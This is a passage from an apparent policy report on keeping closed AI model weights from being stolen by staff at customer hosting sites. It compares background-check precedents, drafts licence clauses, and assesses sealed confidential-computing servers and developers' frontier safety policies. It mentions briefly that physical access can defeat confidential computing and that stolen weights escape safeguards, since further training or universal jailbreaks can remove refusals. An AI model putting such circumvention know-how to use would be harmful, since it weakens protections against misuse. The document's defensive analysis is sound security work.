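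These requirements rest on a federal statute, and anyone who wilfully discloses a tax return can go to prison for up to five years. States may need their own laws to carry out the checks. The Wisconsin Department of Revenue's *Background and Tax Return Filing Checks* (2019) cites a state law that authorises fingerprint screening of state employees, municipal employees and contractors with access to federal tax data. A licence cannot give a developer or a host the authority to run such checks. Some sectors, such as American banking, have their own legal route to FBI records. For hosts in other sectors, the developer would have to accept a commercial search of criminal records, which is usually less complete.

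Companies that run the North American power grid must comply with CIP-004, a standard written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. In the United States, a federal regulator approves and enforces it under statute. Version 7, which took effect in 2024, covers anyone with electronic access or unescorted physical access to a company's more important control systems. The company must confirm each person's identity, search seven years of their criminal history and repeat these checks at least every seven years. It judges the results by its own criteria and keeps evidence for the regulator's auditors. A contractor's employer may carry out the checks if the company has a process for verifying that they met the standard.

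### Checks that rest on contract

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is the closest match to a developer's legal position. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies founded the council that maintains it. The card companies require the banks that process payments to comply by contract, and those banks do the same with shops and service providers. A few American states, including Nevada, have written the standard into law, but elsewhere it applies mainly through these contracts.

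Under Requirement 12.7 of PCI DSS, a company must screen people, within the limits of local law, before hiring them into posts with access to the systems that hold card data. The PCI council suggests checks on employment history, criminal record, credit history and references, and leaves the choice to the employer. For cashiers who see one card number at a time, screening is only a recommendation. The requirement does not require repeat checks, and the card companies never see the results. An outside assessor, where the company uses one, verifies only that the screening takes place.

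British Standard BS 7858 is a code of practice for screening people who work in secure environments. It began in the private security industry, and the 2019 edition extended it to other employers. The employer confirms identity, address and right to work, traces the past five years of employment, including any gaps, and looks for criminal convictions and public records of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy. A person may start work after preliminary checks while the employer completes the rest, normally within twelve weeks. The employer keeps the file, and customers usually receive only an assurance that the person passed. The code is not binding by itself, but customers write it into contracts, and British security firms must follow it to join their regulator's voluntary approval scheme.

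| Precedent | Who must pass a check | Main checks | Repeat | Who judges the result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI criminal-justice rules | Anyone with unescorted access, including contractors | Fingerprints against state and national records | Every five years, recommended | A public official | Federal regulation, plus a fixed contract addendum |
| IRS Publication 1075 | Anyone with access to federal tax data | Fingerprints, local police records, right to work | Every five years | The agency that received the data | Federal statute, plus model contract terms |
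| CIP-004 | Anyone with access to important grid systems | Identity, seven years of criminal history | Every seven years | The grid company | Federal statute |
| PCI DSS 12.7 | New hires with access to card-data systems | Employer's choice, within local law | Not required | The employer | Contract, and statute in a few states |
| BS 7858 | Staff in secure environments | Identity, five-year history, criminal and financial records | Depends on employer and contract | The employer | Contract |

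A body that sets a screening rule without a statute behind it usually leaves the employer to run the checks and judge the results. A developer would probably have to do the same, though it could still require the employer to complete particular checks by a particular date.

### Clauses a developer could write

The host could first give the developer a list of everyone who can read, copy or restore the weights, with each person's employer and place of work. The IRS's model contract requires a contractor to keep such a list and give it to the agency that hired the contractor, and the IRS may ask for a copy. A developer should decide who belongs on the list by what they can do, because a host that goes by job titles may leave out the backup operator. The IRS, for example, counts off-site storage companies, disposal firms and IT support providers as contractors. A thief could use the list to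 find someone to bribe, so the developer would have to guard it.

A manufacturer's engineer who comes once to replace a fan does not need to be on the list. Publication 1075 allows unauthorised maintenance staff to work if an authorised and technically competent person supervises them. The licence could likewise let a host either screen visitors or escort them. The escort has to understand the engineer's work well enough to notice if the engineer clones a drive.

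The employer would screen the people on the list and send the developer a certificate with each person's name, the checks and the date. The developer would not need to see criminal records or credit reports, which reduces the legal difficulties discussed later. It should, however, specify the checks. Early editions of Publication 1075 required a background investigation without specifying what it had to include. According to the IRS, when Treasury auditors asked several state agencies for their policies in 2014, the answers ranged from thorough standards to no checks at all. The IRS published its three minimum checks in September 2016. A licence that required only "appropriate vetting" would probably produce the same range.

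A British host could satisfy the clause by following BS 7858, so the developer would not have to design a screening programme. The licence would then have to deny new administrators access during the standard's twelve-week provisional period, because they could copy the weights on their first day.

Repeat checks need a shorter interval than the five or seven years in the precedents. A model can lose much of its commercial value within two years, so the host might replace it before the first repeat check. The same administrators would probably manage its successor, and a conviction or bankruptcy in the meantime would go unnoticed. The developer could keep the full check at five years and add a yearly signed declaration of new convictions and serious debts, where the law allows an employer to ask. Someone planning a theft could lie on the form, but an employer that later found the lie would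 have clear grounds to withdraw access.

Two-person control means that nobody can reach the weights alone. PCI DSS, the security standard for card payments, already requires dual control when staff manage certain unencrypted cryptographic keys by hand. For a model, the host could split the key that unlocks the weight files between two people, or require a colleague's approval before an administrator can log in to the model server. The administrators should not control the approval system, because anyone with root access to it could approve their own request. Two people could also agree to steal the weights together, which is more likely if they work the same shift for the same employer.

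The IRS allows three business days to disable the account of someone who has left. This is far too slow for model weights, because a 200-gigabyte file takes less than seven minutes to copy to a portable drive that writes 500 megabytes a second. CIP-004 sets a 24-hour limit for removing physical and remote access after a termination, which is better but still gives a resentful administrator enough time to copy the weights. The developer could ask for access to be removed within four hours of any departure and, in a dismissal, before the employer tells the person. The IRS already tells agencies to consider disabling accounts before giving a person notice.

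Host administrators would also need some training. Grid companies train people with access at least every 15 months, and the IRS requires contractors to train their people with access every year and have them sign a statement that they understood the training. Training will not stop a determined thief, but it may stop a careless engineer from copying the weights to a test machine, and it tells colleagues whom to call when they see an unexplained transfer. The signed statement also makes it harder for someone to claim afterwards that they did not know the weights were secret.

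A right to reject would let the developer refuse a person before the host gives them access. The developer might recognise the name of someone it had dismissed itself, or learn that the person also works for a competitor. If it receives only a certificate, it will seldom have any other reason to object. The clause should set a short deadline, perhaps two working days, after which silence counts as consent. Otherwise, an absent manager at the developer could hold up an urgent repair. The clause should also say that a rejected person is denied access only to the weights, and that employment decisions remain with the employer.

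Finally, a flow-down clause would make the host impose all these duties on its outsourcing firms, and make those firms impose them on their own subcontractors. The IRS's model contract has a strict version, which forbids subcontracting without the IRS's written approval and requires the contractor to put the same safeguards into each approved subcontract. Agencies must also notify the IRS at least 45 days before they disclose data to a contractor, and state how many workers are involved, where they work and which subcontractors will have access. PCI DSS is less strict, requiring a company to keep a list of its service providers, obtain their written acceptance of responsibility and check their compliance every year.

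A developer could also write an incident clause that covers theft by an authorised administrator, which Google's may not. The 2021 edition of IRS Publication 1075 defined a breach to include access by an authorised user for an unauthorised purpose, and gave the example of such a user selling data. Agencies had to report a breach within 24 hours of discovering it.

### A bank with twelve administrators

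A hypothetical bank licenses a closed model and runs it on its own server. Twelve administrators can reach the weights. Four work for the bank. Two of these are machine-learning engineers who install the model, and two are security engineers who control accounts and logs. An outsourcing firm employs the other eight to run the servers and storage. Five work in the same country as the bank. The other three work in another country, are employed by the firm's subsidiary there, and cover the night shift over a private line.

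The developer has a contract only with the bank. The bank signed its contract with the outsourcing firm two years before it bought the model, and that contract has three years left. It requires the firm to keep the bank's information confidential, but does not require it to screen staff, name them or report when they leave.

| Clause | The bank's four employees | The firm's five in the same country | The three abroad |
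|---|---|---|---|
| Named list | Bank knows the names | Bank knows the account holders, but must ask who uses each account | Same, through the firm and its subsidiary |
| Screening certificate | Bank checks and certifies | Firm must agree to check | Subsidiary must agree, and local records may be hard to search |
| Repeat checks | Bank arranges them | Firm must agree | Subsidiary must agree |
| Two-person access | Bank enforces it through its own systems | Bank enforces it | Bank enforces it, but needs an approver at night |
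| Removal within hours | Bank knows at once | Bank waits for the firm's notice | Bank waits for two notices |
| Training | Bank provides it | Bank can refuse an account until the person completes it | Same |
| Right to reject | Bank moves the person to other work | Bank closes the account; the firm may charge for a replacement | Same |

The bank controls access for all twelve people because its own security engineers open and close the accounts. It can therefore require two-person access and training for the outsourced staff, and reject any of them, even if the outsourcing contract doesn't mention these measures, though the firm may ask for more money. But the bank can't find out for itself whether the firm checked someone's criminal record or when someone resigned, and the firm has not promised to tell it either. If the firm also managed the accounts, as outsourcing firms often do, the bank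 would lose most of its control.

The bank could promise the developer that all twelve administrators will pass a check, but it cannot require this of the firm's eight until the outsourcing contract comes up for renewal. A careful bank would therefore negotiate an amendment with the firm before signing the licence. If the bank instead signed first and then wrote to the firm without knowing whether it would agree, the developer would find out only by asking to see the amendment.

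A second break may occur inside the outsourcing firm, even if the firm accepts the clauses. The three technicians abroad are employed by its subsidiary, a separate company that has not signed anything. The firm probably controls the subsidiary and can order it to comply, but the licence should say "affiliates and subcontractors" so that nobody can dispute that the subsidiary is covered. If the firm hired its night shift from an unrelated agency, it would have no such control and would need another written agreement.

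These breaks add up when someone leaves. One of the night technicians resigns on a Friday evening. The subsidiary tells the firm on Monday, the firm tells the bank on Tuesday morning, and a security engineer closes the account within the hour. Although the bank acts quickly, the technician keeps access for more than three days. A four-hour limit in the licence would put the bank in breach without getting the notice to it any sooner. The bank could instead issue accounts that expire every week unless the firm confirms that the person still works on the contract. That would limit the delay to seven days even if everybody forgets, and daily expiry would limit it to one. Daily expiry seems worth the trouble for the night shift, whose members are the hardest to track.

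Some developers might prefer to exclude the three people abroad. The IRS prohibits anyone, including remote maintenance and help desk contractors, from accessing tax data from outside the United States and its territories, embassies and military installations. If the developer copied that rule, the bank's list would shrink to nine and the most difficult certificates would no longer be needed, but someone in the bank's own country would have to work nights.

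The developer could also have each of the twelve sign an undertaking to it, similar to the certificate that contractors' employees sign under the FBI addendum. This would give the developer a direct commitment from the technician that does not depend on the contracts in between. It would not prove that anyone had screened the technician, and a court abroad might be slow to enforce it.

### Cost, lost sales and unverified certificates

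Hosts would object to the cost, although the checks themselves are cheap. Commercial agencies typically charge between tens and a few hundred dollars per person. Screening the bank's twelve administrators at $300 each would cost $3,600, while a server with eight top-end processors can cost several hundred thousand dollars. Staffing costs more than screening, because filling one extra post around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sickness. The bank could avoid most of this cost if the second person approved logins from home while on call, which would probably be enough for routine maintenance. Renegotiating the outsourcing contract might be the largest expense, because the firm would know that the bank needed its consent.

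Developers would worry more about sales. A host that did not want to hand over names could buy from a competitor with looser terms or choose an open-weight model such as Mistral Large 3. The card companies avoided this problem by adopting one standard together, so a shop that refused it would have struggled to take cards at all. Model developers could also agree on common clauses, although competition law may limit how far rivals can coordinate terms.

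The loss of sales might be smaller than developers fear. Banks that handle card data and companies that run power grids already screen many of the same people, so they could often reuse existing checks. The developer could also apply the clauses only to hosts whose administrators can read its closed weights. If a host switched to an open-weight model, the developer would lose revenue, but no secret weights would be exposed. Hosts that cannot find out who has access to their own servers would be the most likely to refuse, and a developer might reasonably decide not to sell to them. The IRS's reduction from almost 30 items to three suggests that a developer facing resistance could drop some checks and keep the most important ones.

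The objection that nobody will verify the certificates has the most evidence behind it. An early-2000s audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, *Employee Background Investigations Were Normally Completed*, found that checks on IRS employees were generally in order but that the programme for contractors needed improvement. A later report by the same inspectorate described worse lapses, according to Security Magazine's *IRS Failed to do Background Checks on Contractors*. The IRS had given a printing contractor a disk with the names, addresses and Social Security numbers of 1.4 million taxpayers without requiring background checks on anyone who worked on the job. It had also used a courier who had spent 21 years in prison for arson and other crimes. The IRS missed these checks despite having a statute and its own inspectors, so a developer relying on PDF certificates could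 easily miss them too.

Supporters of the clauses can reply that the same public bodies found the gaps by checking for them. IRS reviewers now examine background checks when they visit state agencies, and record a finding against any agency that gave access to someone without a satisfactory check. A State of Oregon guide makes approval to outsource criminal-record work depend on an audit programme in which officials inspect a sample of contractors at least every three years. A developer could similarly ask to see the original screening records for two or three people on each host's list, with sensitive details blacked out where the law requires.

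Mistral and Cohere already have some of the audit rights they would need, though Mistral would have to extend the one in its partner terms to screening. These rights do not cover the outsourcing firm's offices unless the host passes them on. The IRS model contract does this by allowing inspectors into a contractor's premises on 24 hours' notice. In the bank's case, an auditor with time for only a few files should start with the three technicians abroad, since their certificates pass through the subsidiary, the firm and the bank before reaching the developer.

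## The view that host staff should be kept from the weights altogether

The developer would not need certificates for the bank's twelve administrators if none of them could read the weights. It could sell the closed model inside a sealed machine, maintain the software with its own operators, and let the host's staff use the model only through an interface. Background checks are guesses about how people will behave, and a few of those who pass will steal. If the hardware hides the weights from administrators, the protection does not depend on their honesty or on who employs them.

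Keeping host staff from the weights helps most with the people who are hardest to screen. The bank's three night technicians abroad could still restart a sealed server, but they could not copy the model from it. The bank would not have to obtain their certificates through two other companies, and late notice of a resignation would matter much less. A developer with 200 such hosts would otherwise depend on checks of 2,400 administrators, most of whom it does not know. With sealed servers, it might need only a few dozen technicians of its own to install and service the machines, and it could screen them itself.

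### Encrypted memory and attestation

Confidential computing stops the root account from reading the weights in memory. The processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one) with a key that stays in the chip. Programs inside the virtual machine work as usual, but an administrator who reads its memory from outside gets scrambled data. Cisco, which sells servers with this feature, lists system administrators among the people the feature shuts out. The GPUs need protection too, because they hold the weights while the model runs. Dell claims that its Gemini servers keep models and data encrypted from system memory to GPU memory.

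Encrypted memory would do little to protect the weights if an administrator could load altered software into the virtual machine to copy them out. Remote attestation lets the developer check the software before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a short number from the software it has loaded, much like the checksum that hosts use on Google's downloads. It signs this number with a secret the manufacturer built into the chip. The developer's server checks the signature and compares the number with the one for the approved software. If they match, it sends the decryption key over a connection that ends inside the encrypted memory. Altered software produces a different number, so the developer withholds the key.

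For the connected version of Gemini, Google Cloud relies on Intel's attestation system. The host opens an account with Intel and gives Google the access key. Attestation continues while the model runs, so the server needs a permanent internet connection.

### The Cirrascale appliance

Cirrascale, a computing company in San Diego, announced in April 2026 that it would supply Gemini on a single server. The most detailed account, VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), draws on an interview with Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers. The server, a Dell machine with eight NVIDIA GPUs, can sit in Cirrascale's data centre or the customer's building. Driggers said that Cirrascale or the customer owns it, not Google.

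According to Driggers, the model exists only in volatile memory. "As soon as the power is off, the model is gone," he told VentureBeat. If anyone interferes with the confidential-computing protections, the machine switches itself off and stores a marker of the violation. The machine then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026), published two days later, repeats that the model stays in memory and that an intrusion shuts the machine down. It attributes the claim to Cirrascale and also quotes Driggers, so it adds little independent support. In its press release, Cirrascale promises both connected and fully air-gapped deployment but does not mention the tamper marker or confidential computing.

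Google Cloud's documentation for a very similar Dell server confirms the confidential virtual machines and the attestation, but it does not describe a tamper marker or say that the weights stay off the disks. The server has six drives, totaling about 92 terabytes, that store data for the virtual machines running the model. Google does not specify whether this data includes the weights.

Driggers' description of updates suggests that some copy of the weights is stored on a disk. He said that for customers who never allow an outside connection, Cirrascale wipes the old server and delivers another with the new version of Gemini. Unplugging a server for transport erases its volatile memory, so the weights must travel on a disk or some other storage medium unless a technician loads them on arrival. After every power cut, an air-gapped server would likewise need a stored copy or a technician to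 reload the weights. A connected server could download the model again, since Google Cloud includes model downloads in the traffic that the host's firewall must allow. At the minimum connection speed of one gigabit per second, a 200-gigabyte file would take about 27 minutes.

An encrypted copy probably stays on the drives, and only the readable version disappears when the power is cut. That could still be secure, as long as nobody at the site can obtain the key. But the host and the courier would have to guard the drives, which a reader would not expect from the phrase "the model is gone".

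The air gap is harder to reconcile with Google's documents. Google Cloud requires constant internet access for the Dell server, while Sambi says the air-gapped version of the platform runs on hardware Google supplies. An air-gapped Gemini on a server owned by Cirrascale or its customer fits neither description well. It may be a newer arrangement that Google has not yet documented, or Driggers may have meant a machine with a private link to Google.

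Attestation without an outside connection is possible in principle. Fortanix's *Agentic AI with verifiable trust security sovereignty for AI factories and enterprises* advertises a product that checks machines locally, using reference data loaded in advance. But whoever controls the local checker decides which software passes, so the developer would have to seal the checker off from host administrators as well. If a flaw were discovered in the processor, the developer could not withdraw its approval until somebody carried an update to the site.

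### Vendors' claims and independent evidence

Much of the case for sealed hardware rests on statements by companies that sell it. Dell claims in material on its Gemini platform that attestation and encryption in use prevent tampering or exfiltration "at every level". In April 2026, NVIDIA said more specifically that infrastructure operators cannot see or alter prompts and fine-tuning data, which is a promise to the host about the host's own information. Enterprise AI World's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Bring Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises* reports an earlier statement more relevant to the weights, that model owners can protect against unauthorised access or tampering. None of these companies cites an independent test of whether an administrator can get Gemini's weights out of the server.

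Google can cite one outside approval. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced that the air-gapped platform was authorised for US Secret and Top Secret missions. The authorisation means that officials trust the platform with the government's information. It does not establish that the people running the platform cannot copy Google's model, and at a classified site those people would normally hold clearances anyway.

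Specialists regard the technology as important and unfinished. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research what AI security needed most. Confidential computing for weights and other sensitive components ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for a company that sells security assessments. Gekker and colleagues also list personnel vetting for access to sensitive AI capabilities as a separate priority, so they do not treat better hardware as a replacement for vetting.

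Since 2025, researchers have shown that people with physical access to a server can defeat some of the protections that confidential computing depends on. VentureBeat's claim that even physical possession of the appliance gives no access to the model is therefore too strong. The protection is strongest against an administrator who logs in remotely and weaker against someone who can spend hours alone with the machine. A developer that sells sealed servers can stop worrying about most of the host's IT department, but it still needs rules about who may touch the hardware.

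### What remains in the contract

If the bank replaced its ordinary server with a sealed one, the developer would need a different list of people. It could remove the storage administrators and the night shift abroad. It would add the technicians who work in the server room, including some who never had an account on the machine and were not among the original twelve. The table shows how the clauses from the previous section would change.

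| Clause | Host administrators can read the weights | Sealed server |
|---|---|---|
| Named list | Everyone who can read, copy or restore the weights | Everyone who can enter the room or open the rack |
| Screening | Everyone on the list | People who may be alone with the machine |
| Two-person control | Logging in to the model server | Opening the case or moving the machine |
| Removal after a departure | Accounts, within hours | Keys and door passes, within hours |
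| Visiting engineers | Screened or escorted | Escorted, even if the employer has screened them |
| Incident notice | Access to or copying of the weights | A missing machine or part, a broken seal, a tamper marker |

The licence could first cover custody of the server, by fixing its location, requiring a locked rack and forbidding the host to move it without the developer's consent. Google already has a partial inventory, because Google Cloud asks the host for the server's service tag and an identifier for each data drive before installation. It also requires the server to include a Dell feature for checking that the components delivered match those that left the factory. The server weighs 113 kilograms and would be difficult to carry out unnoticed, but someone could take a drive out in a pocket.

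Making the host pay for lost equipment is a poor substitute for these rules. Google Cloud's 2023 terms for equipment on customers' premises made the customer liable for any loss or damage while the equipment was in the customer's possession. That makes sense when Google owns the hardware. A host that owns the server already bears the loss of the machine, and the server's price has little to do with the value of the weights. Requiring the host to report a missing machine within an hour would help the developer more, because the developer could then refuse any further request for the key.

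The ban on tampering must define tampering. According to Driggers, a violation takes the whole appliance out of service, and the smallest installation has only one. A technician who sets off the mechanism by mistake might leave a bank without its model for days, and would be tempted to blame a power failure. The contract should specify who pays for the replacement and treat mistakes reported at once more leniently than hidden ones. The marker also cannot identify the person responsible. The host would need door records and camera footage for that, and the developer should require it to keep them for at least as long as it might take to inspect a returned machine.

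Google requires the host to buy on-site service, so a Dell engineer may open the server for maintenance. The same parts list includes Dell's installation service. A host employee with enough technical knowledge to follow the work should stay with the engineer throughout and record which parts the engineer installs and removes. If the server is sealed, screened engineers should be escorted too, because the danger is unobserved time with the hardware and escorting them takes the bank only a few hours a year.

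Failed drives are difficult to dispose of because they can hold secrets belonging to both the host and the developer. The "Keep Your Hard Drive" option leaves them with the host, but the developer might want them back in case they contain an encrypted copy of the model. A host such as a bank would be reluctant to send away a drive that may also hold its employees' prompts. Destroying the drive on site, with a witness from each side and a record of its serial number, would suit both.

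Whole machines can go back to the supplier after the host has erased its own data. Google Cloud's *Return the device*, instructions for a separate air-gapped appliance, tells customers to return a retired or broken unit to Google after removing and destroying its YubiKeys (small physical security keys). This presumably prevents anyone who intercepts the parcel from getting both the machine and its keys. A licence for a sealed Gemini server could include the same rule and add a deadline, because an insider would have plenty of time to attack a machine forgotten in a storeroom.

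### Who vets the operators

If the host's staff are kept out, someone else needs access to run the system. Google Cloud fills this role for the connected product, but when the system comes through Cirrascale, Cirrascale's staff may do much of the work. Network World reports that Cirrascale takes the server from Dell and installs Gemini and Google's platform itself. On its product page, Cirrascale offers a "hands-on team" to set up the system and keep it running, but does not mention how it screens that team. A customer can also buy the server outright and still have Cirrascale run Gemini on it as a managed service, so the server's owner is not necessarily its operator.

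Google's published terms do not fill this gap. Under Google Cloud's air-gapped terms, a partner that resells or supplies the platform takes the customer's place. If Cirrascale supplies Gemini on these terms, Cirrascale must limit access to Designated Persons, but as with any other customer, Google does not require it to check their backgrounds. The company hosting the server would be bound only by what it had promised Cirrascale.

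Some of the most important insiders work for the developer and never visit the host's site. Attestation confirms that a server runs software the developer has approved, so an employee who could get a malicious version approved could defeat the protection on every server at once. The developer should apply to these employees at least the checks it would otherwise demand of a host's administrators, and should not let one person approve a release alone.

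Supporters of sealed hardware can fairly answer that this is an easier problem, because the developer employs these people, can read their personnel files and can dismiss them. It can do none of this with a bank's outsourced night-shift staff. The answer is weaker for a partner's staff, whom the developer knows only through another contract. The bank also has a reason to want visitors screened, because it is admitting strangers to a room full of its other machines. It could reasonably ask Google or Cirrascale for the same kind of screening certificate that a developer might ask of the bank.

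### Developers without sealed hardware

Cohere and Mistral do not require sealed hardware in their published terms. Mistral's partner terms do set a standard based on how the host protects its own secrets, but a host that does not use confidential computing for those secrets would not normally have to use it for the weights.

Both companies could change this for their closed models without building their own hardware. Cisco, for example, sells servers that support confidential computing on Intel and AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Firms such as Fortanix sell the software that checks them. The developer would still have to run or rent an attestation service, limit hosts to approved machines, and find people to install and repair those machines.

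Some hosts would refuse sealed servers, because they chose Cohere or Mistral so that they could run everything themselves on a network no outsider can reach, and their security staff could not open the software on these servers. A developer would have no reason to require sealed servers for a model such as Command A, whose weights anyone can download. For a closed model that is expensive to replace, sealed servers would protect the developer better than a certificate for each of twelve administrators, and the developer would have far fewer people to screen.

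## The view that the strongest weights should not go to unvetted hosts

A developer can also decline to install its strongest closed models on a host's premises. Customers would instead use them over a network, from data centres run by the developer or a close partner. Supporters of this view object to putting a dangerous model in a building whose staff neither the developer nor a government has vetted. They could still accept on-premises hosting for open-weight models and for older closed models that a thief would gain little from stealing.

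### Why the number of sites matters

Each new host adds at least one copy of the weights, often some backups, and another group of administrators. A single leak from any host is enough to release the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that every host had a 0.5% chance per year of losing the weights to an insider. If the hosts were independent, the chance of at least one leak among n hosts in a year would be 1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ, or about 10% for 20 hosts and 63% for 200. Screening that halved the risk at every site would still leave 200 hosts with a 39% chance, so the developer would be safer with 20 unscreened hosts than with 200 screened ones. Real hosts are not fully independent, since several may use the same outsourcing firm.

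For some models, the public has more to lose from a leak than the developer does. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, describes such models in its policy on catastrophic risks, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The first group is models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic treats both theft of the weights and misuse of its products as routes to that harm.

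The thief would escape the developer's safeguards, as with any stolen model. Anthropic (2026) describes classifiers, separate models that check each request and answer passing through its service. In its earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company expected that further training would probably remove a model's own refusals easily.

### RAND's five security levels

Most developers that set a standard for protecting weights refer to RAND (2024), an American research organisation's study that drew on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. RAND (2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs. The table lists the other four levels, with the measures most relevant to insiders and to copies of the weights.

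| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures against insiders | Copies and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Insiders are outside the threat model | All copies on a limited number of controlled, monitored systems |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An insider-threat programme, and security tests that simulate insiders | Fewer people with access, who work through software that makes copying hard |
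| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | A stronger programme, with occasional tests of employees' integrity | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who has access | Storage with no outside connection, and rules against carrying large amounts of data out |

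Each security level (SL) includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, although the measures at that level do not address them. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach.

RAND wrote for developers protecting their own systems and assumed that customers would mostly use a model over the internet, but its reasoning also applies to hosts. It warned that weights can be stolen from a less secure extra copy even when security is otherwise comprehensive. If a developer protects its own data centre at SL4 but sends the weights to a host at SL2, a thief only needs to defeat the host's SL2 security.

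The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to around the "low tens", while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The bank in the earlier example has twelve administrators, which would satisfy the stricter experts if the bank held the only copy.

An air gap makes a host look more secure on RAND's scale than it is. At SL5, RAND wanted isolated storage, which an air-gapped host roughly has, but it also wanted rules that would stop even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. A host whose administrators bring in updates on portable drives lacks that second protection and may not reach SL3.

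Since 2024, the technology has changed more than RAND's security levels have. RAND's experts strongly agreed that confidential computing was the best next step, but RAND judged it not ready for production at the time. Google now uses it for connected Gemini. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to developers' know-how, identifying 44 ways to steal the techniques behind a model and proposing five further security levels for them. A leak of a host's copy partly exposes this know-how because, as RAND noted in 2024, a thief may be able to infer a model's design from the structure of its weights. Gekker and colleagues call for companies and government to vet personnel together, which suggests that they do not expect developers to manage it alone.

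### Anthropic's policy and third parties

Anthropic came closest to a published rule on hosts in version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025. Once a model could significantly help people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction, the company had to meet the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. This covered both misuse and theft of the weights, and for each, Anthropic had to document how its models would meet the criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". The company first applied the standard to Claude Opus 4, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

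Anthropic probably had in mind partners like Amazon and Google, whose clouds already offered its models. But the clause's literal wording would also have covered a bank's server room.

A footnote would have excluded the bank's administrators from Anthropic's standard. Anthropic committed to protecting against "basic" insider risk, which it defined as risk from people with neither lasting nor temporary access to the systems that process the weights. Anyone who had such access, or could request it, counted as a "sophisticated" insider, whom the standard did not cover. The bank's twelve administrators can all reach the weights, so they would all have been sophisticated insiders. Anthropic would have had to show that the bank could stop a receptionist or an application developer from stealing the model, but not that it could stop a storage administrator.

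Anthropic said the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards generally, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought the few employees able to steal the model did not change the risk much. That argument is weaker for hosts, because they could multiply the number of people able to steal the model many times over. It also does not account for a single thief posting the model online, where large numbers of people could use it without safeguards.

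Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, no longer contains the third-party clause. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it adopted under ASL-3. A designated officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. This officer would presumably see any proposal to install Claude at a bank, but would find no specific test for the bank's staff. Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months on the security of its publicly deployed models. The report should cover any on-premises installation that weakened this security, although Anthropic may withhold sensitive details such as contractual secrets.

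The policy also makes recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to on its own. For models that could replace the scarce specialists needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. For models that could automate AI research, it adds that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. This addition is aimed at the developer's own employees and contractors, up to the chief executive, and does not mention customers' staff. A developer that followed the SL4 recommendation would still have to refuse most hosts, because few companies could provide the isolation, hardware limits and staff testing that RAND describes.

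### OpenAI, Google and the European code

OpenAI has a comparable policy, the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version requires sufficient safeguards and security controls before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. The controls concern OpenAI's own systems and the people who work on them, and the framework does not set separate rules for a customer's administrators. OpenAI could hardly claim to meet the standard if it gave the weights to a host with much weaker controls, but it would be judging its own compliance.

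The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework links dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. Google recommends security roughly equal to SL2 for models that cross its thresholds for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Google does not appear to have explained publicly how it applies this framework to on-premises Gemini.

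Google could say that the models it supplies to hosts have not crossed the thresholds, that it operates the software itself, and that on connected machines it seals the model off from the host's staff. These answers are plausible for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they would need more support if Google began supplying its strongest models to air-gapped sites, where it cannot watch the machine from outside. Google recommends SL2 for a weapons-capable model, but RAND left insiders out of that level, so Google could follow its own recommendation without addressing the risk from the host's administrators.

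The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a screening rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers of the most capable models can sign the code to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere have signed. The code's security annex calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to unpublished weights or to the systems that control that access. An outsourced storage administrator at a bank that hosts a model has access to such systems.

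It is less clear whether the administrator is one of the "employees and contractors". The developer makes the commitment, so the phrase most naturally means the developer's own employees and contractors, and a bank's storage administrator is neither. But the developer must protect its models throughout their life, including while they are on a host's server, so a regulator could reasonably conclude that the duty still applies after the weights move to another company's building. The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail until the European Commission says otherwise. Even under the broader reading, the developer would have to obtain the checks through a contract with the host.

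All these commitments leave developers considerable freedom. Stelling and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies with risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere, which sells on-premises models, scored lowest at 8%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its word. The scores measure written commitments, and some companies may do more in practice.

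### Which developers decline

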